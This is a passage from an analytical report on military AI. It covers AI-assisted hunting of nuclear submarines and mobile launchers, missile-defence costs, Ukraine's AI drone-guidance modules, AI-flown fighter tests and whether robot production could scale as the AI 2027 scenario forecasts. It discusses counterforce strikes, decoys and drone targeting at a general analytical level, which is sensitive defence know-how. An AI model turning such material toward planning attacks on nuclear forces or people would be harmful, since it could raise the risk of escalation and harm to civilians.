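Some researchers expect much more from new sensors. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) concluded that missile submarines' advantages were likely to disappear over the following 30 years. In an article reported by Asia Times, David Stupples argues that AI could make the oceans transparent by combining data from many sources into one picture and predicting where submarines will go.

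*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. A large fleet of radar satellites would look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, and a second fleet would shine lasers into the sea, which can detect submarines down to about 200 metres. The proposal depends on AI making the satellites cheap enough to build in large numbers.

Cheap satellites would not solve the physical problems. Missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth, which makes their wakes much harder to see from space. Thick cloud blocks lasers, and it covers the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick adds that any object about 10 metres across would look like a contact, so floating decoys would quickly fill the map with false contacts. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater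 drones would have to follow them. His plan therefore still requires drones to trail submarines for long periods, which is what makes the drones in *AI 2027* so hard to believe.

The more optimistic forecasts could be right if AI discovers an effect that nobody has thought of. Stefanick and Sanchez can only assess sensors that people have proposed. Known physics strongly supports Stefanick's conclusion that submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years or more, but the conclusion is less certain for sensors that a superintelligence might invent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar exception for a very fast AI takeoff.

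### Missiles on roads

Mobile missile launchers are easier for AI to find than submarines because they move on land, where cameras and radar work. Winter-Levy notes that armies also often parade them in public, so there are plenty of pictures for training recognition software.

For launchers, time matters more than recognition. An attacker who has seen a launcher must destroy it before it drives away, or destroy everywhere it could have gone. At 60 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 2,800 square kilometres after 30. If one warhead destroyed all launchers within 5 km (an invented figure), the attacker would need at least 4 warheads after 10 minutes and 36 after 30. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, and AI could narrow it further by predicting the driver's route.

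Faster analysis saves part of that time, as Maven did in the Iran war, but the weapon still takes time to reach its target. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes, but the submarine would first have to get that close.

The defender has inexpensive ways to make mobile launchers harder to find. Winter-Levy and Lalwani draw on a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear analyst now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggests hanging nets over roads and building decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Driving faster helps too, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area where it might be.

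The Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do, is a poor precedent for finding mobile missiles. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky and spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scuds, but the US Air Force's own survey of the war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher, as opposed to a decoy or an ordinary truck. Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, so the same hunt would go better today. But China is far larger than Iraq, has air defences and would be hiding nuclear weapons.

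Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would avoid the warhead problem by going to the launchers and sabotaging them. They would first need to cross hundreds or thousands of kilometres on tiny batteries, or be carried by something larger, and then receive an order to act together. They would not help against submerged submarines.

### Defences and command networks

Missile defence could in principle intercept the few weapons a first strike missed, but the 99 per cent interception rate reported for Israel and its partners in 2024 would not be enough. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 200 warheads from one escaped submarine, the defence would need a 99.995 per cent chance of stopping each one. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

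Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, building more interceptors would make sense.

That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts that military hardware will become about ten times cheaper to develop and make by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor's cost down only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even at equal cost, the United States could win a spending race with Russia, because its economy is, by Winter-Levy's account, 15 times the size of Russia's. It would struggle much more against China, or against any rival that added cheap decoys to its missiles.

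Even the tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where producing and launching the rockets takes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research, sales and administration take up the rest. If AI made the rest free, a rocket would become two to three times cheaper. Making it ten times cheaper would also require cutting production and launch costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of this is possible, because some satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

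An attack on command networks would need no interceptors. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but also the most uncertain. The US nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, from warning satellites to mobile command posts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. He suggests that hacking might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to work. A delay helps only an attacker that already knows where the weapons are, so this approach also depends on sensors that can find them.

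### Countermeasures and faster design

A country trying to hide its forces can make its submarines quieter, add decoys, build more launchers or prepare to fire before incoming warheads land. Sonar decoys are especially cheap, since a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough. Russia has designed an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of about 1,400 km, but it is unclear whether the drone is operational.

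AI could also strengthen the defender, and Stefanick expects the defender to benefit first, because a country can collect years of sound recordings from its own coastal waters and keep its drones close to their charging stations. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at exposing one. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes a major Chinese expansion already under way under the sea, designed to undermine American superiority there.

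Pimpale replies that countermeasures take time, and a country with much better AI would defeat each one before its rival could produce the next. His longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country could acquire the ability to disarm a rival 2 to 5 years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

The argument that countermeasures might arrive too late is convincing for those that take long to build, such as quieter submarines, because a new class of missile submarine takes a decade or more. It is much less convincing for nets, noisemakers and false launchers, which a country could produce in months with ordinary factories and no advanced AI. Meanwhile, the attacker would have to launch hundreds of satellites and send thousands of drones to sea, and the rival could see at least some of them coming. A superhuman designer could work out an answer to a new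 decoy in an afternoon, but refitting every drone would take longer.

The greatest danger would come from an advance that needed no visible construction, such as much better sonar software or a way into the command network, because a rival could not start countermeasures against something it had not noticed. But the country with the advance could hardly test the system against a whole enemy fleet without revealing it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know, with 100 per cent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

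### Fear before the weapons exist

A defender can start to worry on much weaker evidence than the near certainty an attacker needs before striking. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's AI that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Because a government cannot inspect its rival's software, it may lose some of that confidence even if the system does not work.

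Pimpale expects governments to react before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors. They would have reason to build more warheads, shorten decision times, threaten one another's satellites and attack the supply of chips and AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise expect a state to take serious risks to preserve a threatened deterrent. *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026) concludes that AI leaves deterrence in place but leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and makes attacks on nuclear forces more appealing.

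Something similar happened in the 1980s. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The United States never built the shield, but Soviet leaders took it seriously enough to plan countermeasures. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the project to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

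Launch on warning is probably the most dangerous reaction, because it costs little and a government can adopt it quickly. A country that fires as soon as its sensors indicate an attack no longer needs its launchers to survive one, which defeats much of the purpose of a system for finding them, but it does need its sensors to be right. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

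## Drones and robots: refitting weapons in service and building new ones

A military can add AI to weapons it already uses or build new weapons designed for AI. Ukraine has been refitting its drones on a large scale since 2025, while *AI 2027* mainly describes new robots built in converted factories. Refitting is much faster because the factories, crews and spare parts already exist, but the AI is limited to the camera, computer and radio that the weapon can carry.

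### Ukraine's guidance modules

Ukraine's standard attack drone is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot sees through its camera. The radio link often fails in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops behind a hill or comes close to a Russian jammer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, the TFL-1, to deal with this. After the pilot finds a target and locks on to it, a small computer steers the drone through the final 400 to 500 metres without a signal, according to RBC-Ukraine.

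This is a modest kind of AI, which the Kyiv Independent compares to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. It spread because it is cheap and easy to add. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how such software can work on many types of drone, so each maker can keep its own design. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that new operators can learn to use the TFL-1 in about 10 seconds.

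In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy began mass production of one of its most popular models with the TFL-1 built in. By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were producing tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month, DroneXL (2026) reported. The armed forces could order a new model with a range of 40 km within a few months of the start of the joint project to develop it. In July 2026, Ukraine also began receiving 50,000 Shrike drones, paid for by the German government and fitted with a rival module, according to Janes (2026). Trench Art reports that AI guidance also reached larger, fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026.

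Its claimed effects are large. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. In an article by Litnarovych, he said the general gain was two- to fourfold. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025).

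Azhnyuk is selling the product, and the brigades that try new equipment first may also have the best pilots, but the module pays for itself even if he exaggerates a great deal. Vyriy's drone costs 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) with the module, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports The Fourth Law's claim that its first products add 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. The table uses UAS Vision's higher figure of about $100 per module, which implies that the same drone would cost about $350 without one.

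| Drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 20% | 5 | $1,750 |
| With the module | 25% | 4 | $1,800 |
| With the module | 40% | 2.5 | $1,125 |
| With the module | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |

The module breaks even at a hit rate of about 26 per cent. At 80 per cent, 50,000 drones fitted with it would do the work of 200,000 ordinary ones. Good guidance can therefore replace a lot of factory capacity, which matters for a country that cannot build factories quickly.

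It is harder to tell how much of Ukraine's drone campaign depends on AI, because the published totals of drone hits do not separate AI-guided drones from others. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. Specialists check video of each hit, although a hit does not always destroy the target. If pilots launched 50,000 TFL drones in a month and 80 per cent of them hit, those hits would make up about a sixth of October's total. Other companies' modules would add to that share, but more drones and better pilots could also explain much of the increase since January.

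Ukraine uses AI guidance in part of its drone force, but its ground robots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 a National Guard regiment's robot drove itself 19 km on a supply run, the unit's first such mission (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission*, 2026). In November TENCORE was preparing to mass-produce an add-on AI module that, by combat units' own count, saves more than 30 per cent of their ground robots (Militarnyi, *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs*, 2026).

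### The X-62A and the cost of a mistake

AI has taken much longer to reach fighter aircraft. In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI first flew a real fighter, the X-62A, in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that engineers had built decades earlier to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so its computers could already take over the controls. Even so, it took three years to get from winning in a simulator to dogfighting in the air. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board but never had to take over during the dogfights.

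The US Air Force then began modifying six ordinary F-16s to test similar software on something closer to a frontline aircraft. In May and June 2025, AI from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E, a new Swedish fighter, in mock long-range combat, again with a safety pilot on board. Weapons are much quicker to refit when their designers expect new software. Saab, which makes the Gripen, had kept the flight-control software separate from the tactical software, so engineers could add the AI without changing the code where errors are most dangerous.

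Cheap drones reached the front sooner largely because little is lost when one fails. The TFL-1 hit its target in all of its first 10 test launches, and army units immediately asked for 30 more modules. A module with a true hit rate of only 74 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is good enough for a $450 drone. The air force might want to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software in a fighter with a person on board causes a crash less than once in 1,000 flights. That would take about 3,000 flights without a crash. Simulators can replace some of those flights, but only after engineers have shown that the simulator behaves like the aircraft.

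A superhuman AI could write the flight software in an afternoon and probably find many of the errors before the first flight. It would shorten flight testing much less. Testing uncrewed aircraft carries an intermediate level of risk, because a crash kills no pilot but may still destroy an aircraft worth millions of dollars.

### What a refit cannot change

A superhuman model needs far more computing power than a $100 module can provide. It can control a weapon from a datacentre, but only over a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The Cipher Brief points out that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave access to its models only through the cloud, so the military could not build them into weapons. In *AI 2027*, the robots of May 2028 are smarter than people while large AIs control them over the internet, but they fall back on smaller AIs in their own bodies when the connection fails, so jamming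 could leave them competent but no longer superhuman.

But superhuman AI could improve a drone without running on it. It could design a better guidance program in a datacentre and test it on recorded attacks, and technicians could then copy it on to thousands of drones overnight. Ukraine's battlefield software, DELTA, already collects videos of strikes, and Averre reports that engineers and AI systems learn from them. Ukraine is also offering the data to allies that want to develop their own military AI. Updating drone software is probably the fastest way for superhuman AI to affect physical weapons, because it needs no new factory.

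The camera would still limit the result. Suppose a cheap thermal camera has 256 pixels across and a 50-degree field of view. At 500 metres, its picture covers a width of 466 metres, so each pixel covers about 1.8 metres and a seven-metre tank is four pixels long. Software can follow four warm pixels, but they are too few to show whose tank it is or whether it is a heated decoy. At 100 metres the tank is 19 pixels long, which gives better software much more detail to use. A better camera would solve the problem at long range, but would cost more and come from another factory.

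Jamming remains a problem until the last 500 metres, because the pilot needs a link to reach the area and choose the target. On a 40 km flight, that leaves the drone exposed for almost 99 per cent of the distance. To do without the pilot, a drone would have to navigate without satellite signals and recognise its own targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that operators still generally had to identify targets and retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings.

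*AI 2027* lists smuggled attack drones that need no radio signal among its weapons for 2028, and further progress in guidance would bring them sooner. Ukraine did something similar in June 2025, when it hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bombers on several air bases, though human pilots controlled them through mobile-phone networks. Ukraine said the operation took about 18 months to prepare, and better guidance would do little to speed up the smuggling.

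### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* describes new production on a far larger scale. In the race ending, the special economic zones make a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting car factories in February 2028, when production is forecast to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

In the slowdown ending, the United States builds about a million cars a month, and converting 10 per cent of its car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. This estimate assumes one robot for each car those factories would have built, and it is only a tenth of the forecast of a million robots a month.

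A note to the forecast explains that the million includes every new kind of robot, among them autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. It also argues that the conversion could be faster than any in history, because almost a million superintelligences would manage it and track every part from every supplier. As a partial precedent, it cites Nvidia head Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built a huge datacentre in about a tenth of the usual time. The note is very sceptical of that remark, and says that taking it at face value would have produced a much faster forecast.

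However, even if OpenBrain converted a tenth of the car factories overnight, they would make only 100,000 robots a month by the scenario's estimate. The other 900,000 would have to come from more factories, more robots per factory, or a broader definition of a robot.

Robots are much lighter than cars, which could allow more of them per factory. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a car weighs 1,500 kg and a robot 80 kg, and that a converted factory can process half the weight it did before:

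robots per car = (1,500 × 0.5) ÷ 80 ≈ 9.4

A tenth of the American car industry would then make about 940,000 robots a month, almost exactly the number *AI 2027* needs.

Weight is a poor guide, though, because a humanoid robot has many more precise moving joints than a car. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) instead compares factories by floor area, and estimates that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. That supports a ratio of one robot per car and does not close the gap. The robot figure may be too high, because it is based on the target of a plant that currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

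Converting nearly all the country's car factories would also produce a million robots a month, but it would leave Americans with almost no new cars. A broad definition of "robot" may be the easiest way to make the figure plausible. *AI 2027* notes that many of its new robots do not move around and are really machine tools. If small drones also count, the world already exceeded that rate in 2025, when it made about 1.3 million drones a month.

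The table gives Denain and Rivière's figures for world output. The last column shows the output they consider clearly achievable if demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
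| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million |

Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating the trend. Very few are being made, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because today's humanoids can do little useful work.

Drones are much easier to mass-produce than humanoid robots. FPV drone production started in small workshops and passed two million a year without purpose-built factories. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)). If superhuman AI does produce an arsenal quickly, that arsenal will probably consist of small drones long before it includes many humanoids.

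### Factories and parts

Converting the factories may not be the hardest part of the forecast. Denain and Rivière say an American car plant can retool for a new product in 6 to 10 months. Their example is a Ford plant that switched from petrol to electric cars, which is an easier change than switching from cars to robots. OpenBrain has four or five months, from February to the middle of 2028, so its AI would have to convert plants about twice as fast as normal. Still, an AI that can watch every workstation at once could conceivably do that.

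Parts are a more serious problem. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's supply of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If all the robots in *AI 2027* were humanoids, building a million a month, or 12 million a year, would take 24 times that supply. Robots with very dexterous hands would need even more.

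Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand, because the gears need far less precision than computer chips. Their main objection to *AI 2027* would therefore be its timing. They consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, three years after the surge begins, while *AI 2027* reaches 12 million a year in about a third of that time.

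Growth rates give a similar result. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production might reach 200,000 a year, or about 17,000 a month, by the end of 2027. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double every two months. To reach it by the middle of 2028, output would have to double every month. At the wartime growth rates they use as a guide, output would double about every five or six months.

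None of this refutes *AI 2027*, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. But it does show how heavily the forecast relies on superintelligence, which has to speed up growth about threefold in the race ending and five- or sixfold in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* estimates that superintelligent managers could convert the economy about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War, but calls this very uncertain.

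### What happened at Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run is the main precedent for such speed. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, its workers built 453 bombers in 468 hours in April 1944, a little under one an hour. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the three years the plant took to reach that rate with the one year the scenario allows.

For most of those three years, Willow Run was a disappointment. It completed only 56 bombers in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Critics called it "Will it Run". In one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100, partly because the plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit and the government had rationed petrol and tyres.

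A superhuman manager could help with some of these problems by scheduling parts, training new riveters individually and catching mistakes before the next shift repeated them. Using robots would avoid losing workers to long commutes, but until robots exist in large numbers, the new factories in *AI 2027* depend on human recruits who need training, transport and housing.

The worst delays came from design changes. Ford's assembly line worked well only while the bomber stayed the same, but the government kept altering it, so workers had to keep rebuilding the tools. Many of the earliest bombers were out of date when they left the plant, and the air force used them for training. Depots elsewhere had to modify later ones before they could enter combat.

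Rapid design progress in *AI 2027* would make this problem worse. By May 2028 its AIs have made decades of progress in a few months. A factory that adopted every improvement would be constantly retooling, but one that fixed its design in February would be making obsolete robots by the summer. A sensible AI would rarely change the hardware, relying on frequent software updates instead, and would build factories with flexible machines rather than Ford's steel dies. Its robots would still be well behind the best designs, which is acceptable if the rival's are too.

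Ford also started with an existing design. The B-24 had first flown in December 1939, before Ford was involved, so the three years at Willow Run include little of the design and testing that a new weapon needs. *AI 2027* has to fit design and testing into 2028, although much better simulation would help.

Cutting three years to one would be hard even for a very fast manager. By the delay formula, a tenfold speed-up would have to apply to about three-quarters of the work. That is conceivable, because coordination caused much of the delay at Willow Run, but construction, toolmaking and staffing caused a large part of the rest. Alexander's doubts about the one-year figure therefore seem reasonable.

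### Faster and slower estimates

Estimates of robot production differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because some assume ordinary managers and others assume superintelligent ones.

| Estimate | Who manages production | Yearly rate | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People | 5–10 million humanoids | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence | 12 million robots of all kinds | End of 2028 |
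| Todd | People | About 1 billion robots | Perhaps under 5 years, if the world converts its car factories |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 1 billion humanoids | About a year after superintelligence |

Kokotajlo gave the last estimate in a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up* and called it a wild guess. It is more than 80 times the output in his own scenario, so the scenario is cautious by his standards. Todd thinks superintelligence could make expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as in the past. He also warns that expansion would take much longer without car factories, since raising output from 10,000 to a billion robots a year takes 17 years if it doubles every year.

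Several readers of Todd's article raised practical objections. One argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant depends on suppliers across whole regions and stops when a single part runs out, and expected robots to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Another suggestion was that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium supply. These objections are stronger against a billion robots a year than against 12 million.

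A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* offers Waymo as a more recent comparison. Its self-driving software basically works, but the company still needs years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. In *AI 2027*, governments waive much of the regulation, which would remove part of that delay but not the time it takes to build the vehicles.

The fastest forecasts depend on robot factories that copy themselves. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that fully automated factories with today's physical technology could reproduce about once a year.

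*AI 2027* supports its figure with Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tonnes. But most of the cars' weight arrives as metal, glass and finished parts from other companies. To copy itself, a robot economy would also have to copy the steelworks, the battery plants and eventually the mines. *AI 2027* answers that the robots could at first buy materials and parts from the existing economy, which would make early growth faster. That works only while suppliers have parts to spare, and they would run out of spare reducers almost immediately.

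Production speed also depends on location. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Much of the supply chain for robot parts is also in China. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it might have better designs but fewer robots than China. Retooling car plants would narrow that gap, which is presumably one reason *AI 2027* starts with them.

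Using robots mainly to build more factories, as in *AI 2027*, also delays weapons production. If output doubles every year, a country that spends a year building factories can then make twice as many weapons a month, but it has few new ones until then. A government that expects an attack within months would have to build weapons now and accept a smaller arsenal later.

### Turning robots into a force

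The Pentagon is reorganising to use drones in large numbers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would take over the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set the first deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

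| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the President a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The entry on career fields shows that this work is at an early stage. A navy that receives 3,000 underwater drones needs people who can launch, recover and repair them, and a career path that keeps those people from leaving for better-paid jobs. Congress could also cause delay, because it must approve a new command of this kind. The memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come in time.

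If the command meets its deadline, it will exist before *AI 2027*'s new weapons arrive in 2028, so organisation would not be the longest delay in the scenario. But initial operational capability normally means that a unit can do a limited version of its job, and the command would start with the drones available in 2027. Training for entirely new robots could begin in simulators, though crews would need real robots to learn how they fail.

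Repairs would also require many people. One commenter on Todd's article calculated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times as much maintenance as an average American car. A combat robot would face harsher conditions, including mud, cold and enemy fire. As a hypothetical example, if an army had 100,000 ground robots that each needed one repair a month, and a technician could do 50 repairs a month, the army would need 2,000 technicians close to the front and enough spare parts for 100,000 repairs a month. Robots could eventually repair one another, but the parts would still have to reach them.

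Ukraine avoids much of this work because its FPV drones fly once and explode. Its units also earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace, so they can quickly buy more of whatever works. The Fourth Law says a strike with its module earns extra points. The Pentagon would find this system hard to copy in peacetime because it would have no strikes to confirm.
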